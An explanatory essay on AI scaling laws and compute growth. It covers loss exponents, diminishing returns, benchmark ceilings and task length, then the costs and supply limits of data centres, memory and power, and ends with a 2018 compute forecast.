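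Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss, L, fell as a power of training compute, C:

L = k · C^(−α)

Here k is a constant, and α (alpha) came to about 0.05. Doubling the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, which is a fall of just over 3%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is 2^20, or about a million, when α is 0.05.

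The same paper notes that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Even a perfect predictor could not know which year will follow the words "she was born in". The loss that would remain is the irreducible loss, L₀. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, allowed for it when they fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

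L = L₀ + a/N^x + b/D^y

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Training takes roughly 6·N·D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should increase both at about the same rate. If it does so, the formula becomes:

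L = L₀ + k · C^(−α), where α = xy/(x + y)

Their values of 0.339 for x and 0.285 for y give an α of 0.155. With that α, halving the reducible loss (the part above L₀) takes about 90 times as much compute.

To test the result, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and trained it on over four times as much text. These changes raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, to 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher's.

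The exponent of 0.155 applies only to the reducible part of the loss, while 0.05 applies to all of it. If a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible, ninety times the compute would halve the remaining 0.3 and bring the total down to 1.85. The 2020 law predicts a fall to 1.6. At this scale, the later formula therefore predicts less improvement despite its larger exponent, and it implies that no amount of compute could halve the total. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the gap between the exponents to the smaller models in the 2020 work, the way it counted compute, and the missing irreducible term. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), one set of results yields an exponent of 0.067 without that term and 0.120 with it.

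Later work has revised the 2022 estimate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and found that the software used for the original fit had stopped before reaching the best fit. Their fit gives an exponent of 0.178. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derive an exponent of one-sixth from the general design of today's models, which they present as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

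| Fit | Exponent | Applies to | Extra compute to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | the whole loss | about 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.155 | the reducible part | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | the reducible part | about 50 times |
| Liu and Gore | 0.167 | the reducible part | 64 times |

Scaling laws have made some impressive predictions. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But a curve that fits existing training runs well can still be wrong about larger ones. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training results and looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard method returned. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run in each set, equally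 good curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, which better software can remove, but some would remain because a few dozen small training runs are not enough to determine the curve precisely.

### The case for steep diminishing returns

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that these laws describe very poor returns. Charts of AI progress usshow compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the amount of compute, so a straight line means that equal gains require exponentially more of it. Under the 2020 law, the required compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy, if accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each clearly better than the model before, but each took about 70 times as much compute.

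The arithmetic is correct, but it would show that scaling is a bad investment only if a model's value rose no faster than its accuracy. Ord accepts that a somewhat better model may be worth far more money, in which case developers can sensibly keep spending until they run short of chips, power or training text.

Ord makes a separate argument about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and its developer adjusts it to favour whatever produced correct ones. OpenAI published two charts for o1, its first model trained this way to reason at length. When o1 used 100 times more compute to answer, its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in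 answering compute, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times more. Ord combined this with rough estimates of how much answering compute gives the same improvement as a given increase in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. He concluded that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

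The early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra computing power because developers started with so little of it. If pre-training uses 100 units of computing power and reinforcement learning uses one, ten times more reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. Once reinforcement learning also uses 100 units, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100.

This second argument rests on weaker evidence than the first. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, the slopes come mainly from one kind of mathematics test, and the final figure is the product of several rough conversion rates. The argument also assumes the method stays the same. Better practice problems, or a better way to tell which steps in a long chain of reasoning helped, could make the slope steeper. The budget arithmetic holds regardless, but only the developers know how much of their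 compute already goes to reinforcement learning.

If returns diminish this steeply, a developer that greatly outspends its rivals should eventually gain little from doing so. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, worked this out for two developers who both start with $1,000. Each year, better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. One developer never raises its budget. The other multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year, which is roughly how fast spending on the largest models had been growing. With the 2022 exponent, their models would compare as follows:

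| Years | Growing budget | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, growing budget | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though one developer spends hundreds of thousands of times as much as the other by year ten. With an exponent close to the 2020 one, the difference peaks after about ten years.

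The model assumes that both developers benefit equally from new algorithms, although companies keep many of theirs secret. It also assumes that both train AI systems to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether the model applies to reinforcement learning, where an AI system can learn things that no human text contains, or to contests in which a small advantage decides who wins.

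Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best models in a low price range had come much closer to the best models overall. When they compared models by size instead, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

### Small falls in loss and long tasks

The last column of the table supports the opposite conclusion. After 15 years the two losses differ by only 0.03, but the larger is 19 times the smaller. Whether the larger developer has a useful lead depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters to its customers.

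A model can gain an important skill while its average loss barely falls. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that learns arithmetic might raise the probability it gives the right answer from 10% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens would fall by 2.2, but its average loss over all the text would fall by only about 0.0002, because so few tokens test arithmetic.

Errors also matter more in longer tasks. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, whose team includes Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, work through a simple case. A task has n steps, the model fails each one with a small probability ε (epsilon), and a single failure ruins the task. The longest task that the model completes half the time is then:

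n ≈ 0.69/ε

A model with an error rate of 1% per step can complete a 69-step task about half the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% extends that length to 693 steps. On a fixed task of 50 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from 61% to 95%. Further improvement can add at most five points to that success rate, but each tenfold cut in errors can still make the longest feasible task about ten times longer.

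Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI model's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, a cheaper model will eventually serve this engineer nearly as well as an expensive one. The second engineer wants to hand over the longest project that the model can be trusted with. Project length has no such limit, so the more expensive model may stay ahead permanently.

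They prove the first part as a theorem. If a measure has an upper limit and never falls as compute rises, the gap between two developers must shrink towards zero, even if one increases its compute exponentially faster. If the measure has no limit, the gap still closes when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), assuming its growth is regular. Very few useful measures grow that slowly, since log(log C) rises by only 7% as compute goes from 10^20 to 10^26 operations. The theorem does not give a date, and the gap can widen for years before it closes.

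In chess, the value of more computing power depends on the opponent. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a supercomputer adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat humans, but it may still add a great deal for someone who wants to beat the best rival engine.

Time horizons measure task length, so they have no upper limit, and they have grown exponentially. The simple model of independent steps explains only a small part of that growth. In that model, halving the error rate doubles the time horizon, so if each halving takes 90 times the compute, each doubling should too. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and that better algorithms made it about three times as effective each year. Together, these trends would multiply effective compute by about 500 in two and a half years, which would lengthen time horizons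 2.6-fold under the model. The formula of Ho and colleagues implies that time horizons grew 45-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were released about two and a half years apart.

Other changes in those years probably account for much of the difference. Developers began training models on long tasks directly, gave them tools, and let them reason for longer. A model that notices its own mistakes can also recover from an error that would have ended the task under the simple model. Even so, task length grew 45-fold while effective compute grew 500-fold, which means tasks got about 50% longer with each doubling of compute. Returns to compute were still diminishing, though far less steeply than you would expect from the loss. Progress looked exponential over time because compute was also growing exponentially.

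### Tests that stop at 100%

Some writers have inferred from scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro that AI is approaching a limit. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) fits an S-shaped curve to MMLU-Pro scores and treats a score of 90% as a sign of human-like general intelligence. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at first, then about three, then less than one.

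Shukla chose the shape of his curve in advance and anchored it to just two models. Because the curve has a ceiling near 95%, it has to flatten, whatever the models can do. He also took his exponent, 0.34, from the 2022 formula's term for model size, but the matching exponent for compute is 0.155. His figures can also support a more optimistic reading. He estimates that going from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times as much compute, which would halve the number of wrong answers with much less than the 90-fold increase that halves the reducible loss.

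El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reports that yearly gains on the MMLU benchmark fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But a model with a high score has fewer points left to gain. Improving from 44% to 60.1% eliminates 29% of a model's errors, and improving from 88% to 91.6% eliminates 30%. MMLU's official answer key also contains some wrong answers, so the real ceiling is below 100%. El Louadi mainly argues against the prediction that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, which he says depends on AI systems starting to improve themselves without human help. The rising spending suggests that this had not yet begun, and it is better evidence for that than the shrinking gains are for a limit on AI progress.

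A flattening score is also poor evidence that progress is continuing. Harder tests and measures without a fixed maximum are more informative, and in 2026 these did not show progress stalling. The Epoch Capabilities Index, following the approach of Ho and colleagues, combines many tests into one scale with no fixed maximum. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model a score of 167 in September 2026, up from 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That rise is at least as fast as the trend of the previous two years.

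FrontierMath's hardest tier contains research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch released the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The best score was 0.5% in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

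Both tests also have a maximum score, so they will soon measure further progress as poorly as MMLU does. None of the three results shows how much of the gain came from compute. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that other factors matter a great deal, since the same model gained 37 points from a change in the software around it. The index does not refute Ord either. Fogelson and colleagues note that the underlying capability scale rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so he would expect steady gains on it from exponentially growing budgets.

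### Better methods and longer answers

Developers can improve a model by training it with more compute, by finding better methods, or by letting it use more compute on each answer. These usually change together, and estimates of their separate effects vary widely.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is where Gundlach's model gets its 2.8-fold yearly gain. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, so better methods could have cut the compute needed by a factor of anywhere from 6 to almost 150 over three years. Ho and colleagues used test scores instead of loss and found a higher rate of progress that was still broadly consistent with such estimates.

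A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on individual innovations from 2012 to 2023, a period in which efficiency had supposedly improved 22,000-fold. Most innovations gave modest savings. Much of the total seems to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. If so, a developer with a small budget gained much less from algorithmic progress than one with a large budget, which weakens the case that small models catch up quickly. Fogelson and colleagues reply that this difference would not change their long-run results, because it has the same effect as faster growth in the larger developer's budget.

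The switch to the transformer appears to have changed the exponent. Liu and Gore think that today's exponents are fixed as long as models keep their present design, and that researchers can improve only the constant, k. With an exponent of one-sixth, reducing k by 10% lowers the reducible loss as much as almost doubling the compute would. But each further halving of that loss would still require 64 times as much compute.

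Forecasts based on compute alone can miss improvements in method. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described predictions for how often AI-written programs would pass their tests. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would increase the pass rate from about 65% to 75%, while $1 billion would bring it to about 80% and $1 trillion to only 90%. But the record pass rate was already higher than those figures, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

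One such method is to let a model try a problem repeatedly. If there is a way to recognise a correct answer, such as a program's test suite, this works like Scherer's parallel approaches. Like them, it helps less if the attempts tend to fail together.

A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. Suppose training costs $100 million and answering questions costs $200 million a year. Using ten times as much compute for training would cost another $900 million. Using ten times as much compute for every answer would cost another $1.8 billion a year, but doing so for only the hardest 1% of questions would add just $18 million a year.

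Heavy use can also justify spending more on training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a model that will handle 35 billion requests. A developer following the 2022 advice would train a model with 70 billion parameters and spend $51.5 million on training and use combined. A model with 21.5 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it is trained on over six times as much text. Training it takes almost twice as much compute, but running it is so much cheaper that the total cost falls to $23.8 million.

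OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show that the largest training run is not always the best use of money. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model. In the company's own tests, GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason at length, solved 87%. GPT-4.5 did better on a multilingual test of general knowledge, scoring 85% to o3-mini's 81%, so the extra pre-training had some benefit.

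GPT-5 followed in August. Epoch AI estimated that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could gain more at the time from reinforcement learning than from another very large pre-training run. GPT-5 still did better on most difficult tests. Epoch expected the next generation to use more training compute again, which fits Ord's point that reinforcement learning's early gains, which took little compute, would run out.

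### Rising costs at the frontier, falling prices behind it

OpenAI charged software developers $75 for every million tokens that GPT-4.5 read and $150 for every million it wrote. It charged $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, which developers also pay for, so the cost of a finished answer fell by less than the price per token.

Prices for a fixed level of AI ability have fallen quickly across the industry. Epoch AI's estimates from 2025 range from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues used the slowest rate, partly because some of the fall may reflect competition between sellers instead of cheaper technology.

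Their figures imply that the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 3.6-fold a year. If both rates lasted five years, the most expensive run would cost about 580 times as much as today's, and the price of matching today's performance would fall by a factor of 59,000. Neither rate is likely to last that long, and the growth in training costs depends on whether developers can get enough chips and power.

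The two trends are compatible because they apply to different products. A company that uses AI to sort invoices can wait a year and buy the same ability for a fraction of the price. A developer that wants to set a new record has to pay to build a new model, and it has limited time to earn the money back before cheaper models can do the same work.

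## From investment to working data centres

A developer with enough money for a record training run still needs a data centre to run it in. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, which have to order chips and start construction long before the model exists. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that developers often have to buy this capacity before they know how much demand they will have. Buying too much hurts their profits, and buying too little drives customers to a rival.

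### From the budget to the server hall

A data centre typically costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A gigawatt is roughly the demand of a million American homes. About $30 billion of the cost is computing hardware, and the rest is mainly buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and land. Alphabet's spending splits similarly. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% on data centres, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Most of the money therefore buys equipment that will need replacing within a decade.

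An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast form of the DRAM in ordinary computers. Factories join the two in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships and package it with the memory about eight weeks before.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Make a processor and package it with memory | about 4 months |
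| Order and receive tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | 12–18 months |
| Fit out the building once the roof is on | about 5 months |
| Build a large power plant | 2–6 years in the past, perhaps 2–3 for AI |

The construction time comes from Sightline Climate, a data firm quoted in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and the fit-out time is the default in Epoch AI's estimates. The largest sites take longer. Those in Epoch's 2025 database took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

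These steps overlap. If a company orders its chips while the building is going up, the chips can arrive before the hall is ready. The building is then on the critical path, and paying for faster chip delivery would not bring the opening forward. If the site also needs a new power plant or grid connection, electricity may take longest, and a hall finished early will stand empty. Chips are on the critical path when their makers have sold out.

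Companies can shorten some of these steps. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. At Colossus 2 it installed seven 35-megawatt gas turbines, with batteries to smooth peaks in demand, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*. With the turbines, xAI could get 245 megawatts without waiting for the grid, about a quarter of what the site's computing hardware could draw by November 2026.

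### What companies have planned and spent

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta own much of the world's AI computing power. A Financial Times count put their combined capital spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. They have raised their plans for 2026 since January, as Fitzgerald's figures show, in billions of dollars:

| Company | 2026 plan, in January | 2026 plan, in October | Spent, July–September |
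|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 | about 45 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 | about 210 |

By the end of September, the four had spent more than $515 billion of the year's planned total. Some of it had nothing to do with AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives a slightly lower quarterly total of $207 billion, apparently because it leaves out some equipment that Amazon leases.

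OpenAI's figures are mostly plans. In February 2026 the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing power by 2030. In July the projection rose to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A July presentation put it at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The two July figures may cover different commitments. The larger would average about $171 billion a year over 2026–30, but OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026.

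Adding OpenAI's plan to the cloud companies' budgets would count some data centres twice, because OpenAI's rent helps pay for what the cloud companies build.

Spending growth also overstates equipment growth when prices rise. Worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high, and almost all the extra money went on higher prices. Memory is only part of a data centre's cost, so the effect on total spending is much smaller. The four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. If the same equipment had cost 20% more, they would have received 53% more of it. Chip improvements have the opposite effect, because each dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing power every year.

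### Why larger projects may slow growth

Epoch AI, using figures up to mid-2025, predicted that computing power would soon grow more slowly because larger projects have longer lead times. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion investment requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At $10–30 billion, the project may also need its own power plant, extending the wait to two or three years. At $300 billion, chip makers would have to build new factories, which takes four to five years.

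Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. This estimate is rough, since the same essay elsewhere gives eight months, and Epoch accepts that it could be four months.

Epoch's second point was that nobody knows what a thousand times more computing power would earn. Investors will therefore prefer to pay for a smaller increase, perhaps tenfold, and see what the resulting products earn before paying for the next. Suppose a company's first tenfold increase takes two years, its second three and its third four. Its computing power grows 3.2-fold a year during the first, 2.2-fold during the second and 1.8-fold during the third.

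The predicted date depends heavily on whether companies wait for one project to pay off before starting the next. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. A cluster that size is almost two tenfold increases away, so if longer lead times only delayed each delivery, the date would slip to about 2032. Epoch assumes the delays accumulate, which moves the date to about 2035. A company that doesn't wait avoids some of this delay, but it loses far more if demand is lower than expected.

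### What they built in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's growth has not slowed yet. Its data centre capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Both rates are faster than the 2.2-fold annual growth in the lead-time forecast.

But OpenAI could grow faster than the industry by renting a larger share of what others had built. At the end of 2025, it used only about 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power. Epoch considers a case in which the two leading developers start with 20% of the world total between them and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow little faster than the world total. Longer lead times may therefore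 affect OpenAI later than Epoch first expected.

Individual sites have run late, mostly by months. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five American sites would pass one gigawatt of total power, including cooling, between January and July 2026. A year later, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimated the power for computing hardware alone at 1,037 megawatts for the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, 946 for Colossus 2 and 824 for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. All three probably exceeded a gigawatt with cooling included. Meta's Prometheus, due to reach a gigawatt in May, had about 676 megawatts for computing hardware in July, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 810–880 in total. Microsoft's site near Atlanta was smaller still.

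Epoch expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, and in July it had put Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts. The evidence of delay is firmer at Abilene. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reports that the builder planned to finish the third and fourth buildings there in March 2026 but had not brought them online by June.

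The next generation of sites may show a clearer slowdown. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July, and that no site would exceed it until October 2027, when one would reach 2.0 million. The record would then rise to 3.7 million by January 2028, which means doubling about every ten months over the 18 months from July 2026.

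Companies have only partly proceeded in steps. They open large sites in phases and revise their budgets during the year. But by September 2026 Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capital budget for the year, and SpaceX planned to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. A company that waited for one round of spending to pay off before starting the next would commit much less.

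### Which shortages money can relieve

With enough money, the industry can expand advanced packaging within a year or two. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC raised its packaging capacity nearly fivefold, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Even this increase left little spare capacity. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output.

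Memory will take longer. Three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM, and one of them, SK Hynix, has sold its output through 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. Buyers now sign contracts of up to five years and pay 25–30% in advance, but the shortage will probably last at least until new factories open in 2028. An AI company can get more memory sooner by outbidding makers of phones and laptops. The amount it can gain this way is limited, because AI data centres already take roughly 70% of the world's supply, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

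Counterpoint Research expects DRAM production capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028. If AI data centres bought 70% of production in 2026 and all of it in 2028, their memory supply would grow about 2.1-fold (1.5/0.7) over those two years. The computing power the industry added each year grew 2.7-fold in 2025 alone. To sustain that growth, engineers would have to get much more computing out of each gigabyte of memory.

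How easily data centres can get electricity depends on where they are built. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that thirty gigawatts of data centres would need about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, and expects the United States and China to meet the demand more easily. A company can install its own turbines or build in Texas, where gas is abundant and permits are easier to get. This can power some sites within a year or two, but large power plants generally take longer.

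Grid connections and local consent are harder to buy. In February 2026, Sightline Climate counted 140 projects due that year, totalling 16 gigawatts, and expected 30–50% to be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists limited power, shortages of grid equipment and opposition from residents among the causes. Only about five gigawatts were under construction at the time, though that was nearly as much as had opened in all of 2025.

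Later in the year, a satellite-data company estimated that about 40% of the American sites due in 2026 would be more than three months late, which the companies denied, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays*. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says such figures exaggerate the problem. It found many sites on schedule, but also some serious delays, including an Oracle site that has slipped to 2029. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 budget by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late, but this was only 3% of the budget.

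### Revenue and the next doublings

The cloud companies used to pay for data centres from their profits, but three of them no longer can. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending. A year later they were $45.2 billion short. Alphabet then lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day, although its cloud sales had more than doubled, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Investors were also worried about its search business. Bank of America still expects capital spending by the largest cloud companies to reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, leaving them about $163 billion short, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). They can borrow to cover such a gap for a time, but lenders will eventually want to see AI revenue.

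OpenAI expected revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, so its $50 billion computing bill would exceed its revenue. The company was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It expected revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. These figures are unaudited and come largely from unnamed sources. OpenAI was also seeking $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first aiming for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

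Anthropic's reported finances look stronger, though they are also unaudited. Its annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Reuters, citing one source, put it above $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic's spending on computing power reportedly doubled to about $6 billion in the second quarter, a rate of about $24 billion a year.

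Total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch. If it can rise to a limit of 4% of world output, it has room to double twice more. At the recent growth rate of about 70% a year, each doubling takes about 16 months, so spending would reach the limit around the start of 2029, ignoring growth in the world economy. Raising the limit to 8% would add only another 16 months.

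Quadrupling computing power every year would bring spending to its limit even sooner. Epoch calculates that once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's supply, capital spending would have to more than double each year, even with better chips. Spending would then double twice in less than two years. Investors might accept a much higher limit if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. If spending levelled off, computing power would still grow, but by a smaller percentage each year.

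### Will supply run short before 2030?

Memory makers expect the shortage to last. SK Hynix's chief financial officer expects supply to fall short of demand through 2030, and Micron, another of the three large producers, expects a tighter market in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Both companies benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts. But buyers have backed the prediction with large advance payments, and a factory not started by 2026 is unlikely to add much supply before 2030.

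The shortage may not last, because suppliers have repeatedly expanded once customers committed enough money, as they did with packaging. Companies may also need less hardware for the same work. Meta, for instance, expects to make its Muse AI app more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But cheaper AI could attract enough new use to offset the savings.

Money may run short before equipment does. The Information, covering a panel of executives whose companies rent out AI chips, reported that capital was becoming the main bottleneck. Those companies need to raise large sums themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Anthropic's revenue has grown exceptionally fast, so its experience may not apply to a developer whose computing costs exceed its income.

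Memory seems the most likely limit on growth until 2028, since companies cannot build new factories much sooner. After that, growth will depend more on whether AI revenue has kept up with spending. If it has not, the new factories could open just as demand weakens. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that today's shortage could end in overcapacity.

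## AI forecasts when spending growth slows

People were already asking in 2018 how long developers could keep raising their spending on AI, although the largest project had probably cost only about $10 million. In May of that year, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute behind the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years.

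### A forecast from 2018

Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated when the trend would become unaffordable. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, but chips took between 4 and 12 years to become ten times cheaper, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the whole yearly research budget of Google or Amazon. Starting from $10 million, the cost would reach that limit after 3.3 tenfold increases, so companies could sustain the trend for about four years. The US government could continue for a year or so longer by spending 1% of national income, as it had on the Manhattan Project. If chips became much cheaper, the trend might last ten years.

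The trend ended much sooner than that. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, written in 2021, found that it had stopped at about the time OpenAI described it. Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* reports that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the leading system of 2012. That was only twice the 2017 record, whereas another two and a half years of the old trend would have multiplied the record by almost 400.

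Carey was right that the growth could not last, but it stopped long before spending reached the limit he calculated. At his prices, a model with twice the compute of the 2017 record would have cost about $20 million, a thousandth of what he thought a company could afford. Developers could have paid for much larger runs but apparently did not yet think them worth the money.

They later changed their minds, and spending grew far beyond what Carey had imagined. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. That money also pays for serving customers and running many experiments, so we can't conclude that any single run cost more than $20 billion. Still, the total shows that a company's research budget in 2018 was a poor guide to what investors would pay once AI products were selling.

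The slower trend mostly delayed compute milestones. Carey expected that by early 2022 a training run could use as much compute as it would take, on a middling estimate, to simulate a human brain for 18 years. If compute grew fourfold a year from the 2020 record, which is closer to what happened, training runs would have reached that level around the end of 2025, almost four years later.

Ben Garfinkel drew a different lesson from the same data in AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit had produced less progress than they thought. Progress would also be harder to sustain, because it depended on growth that could not continue.

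### From computing power to time horizons

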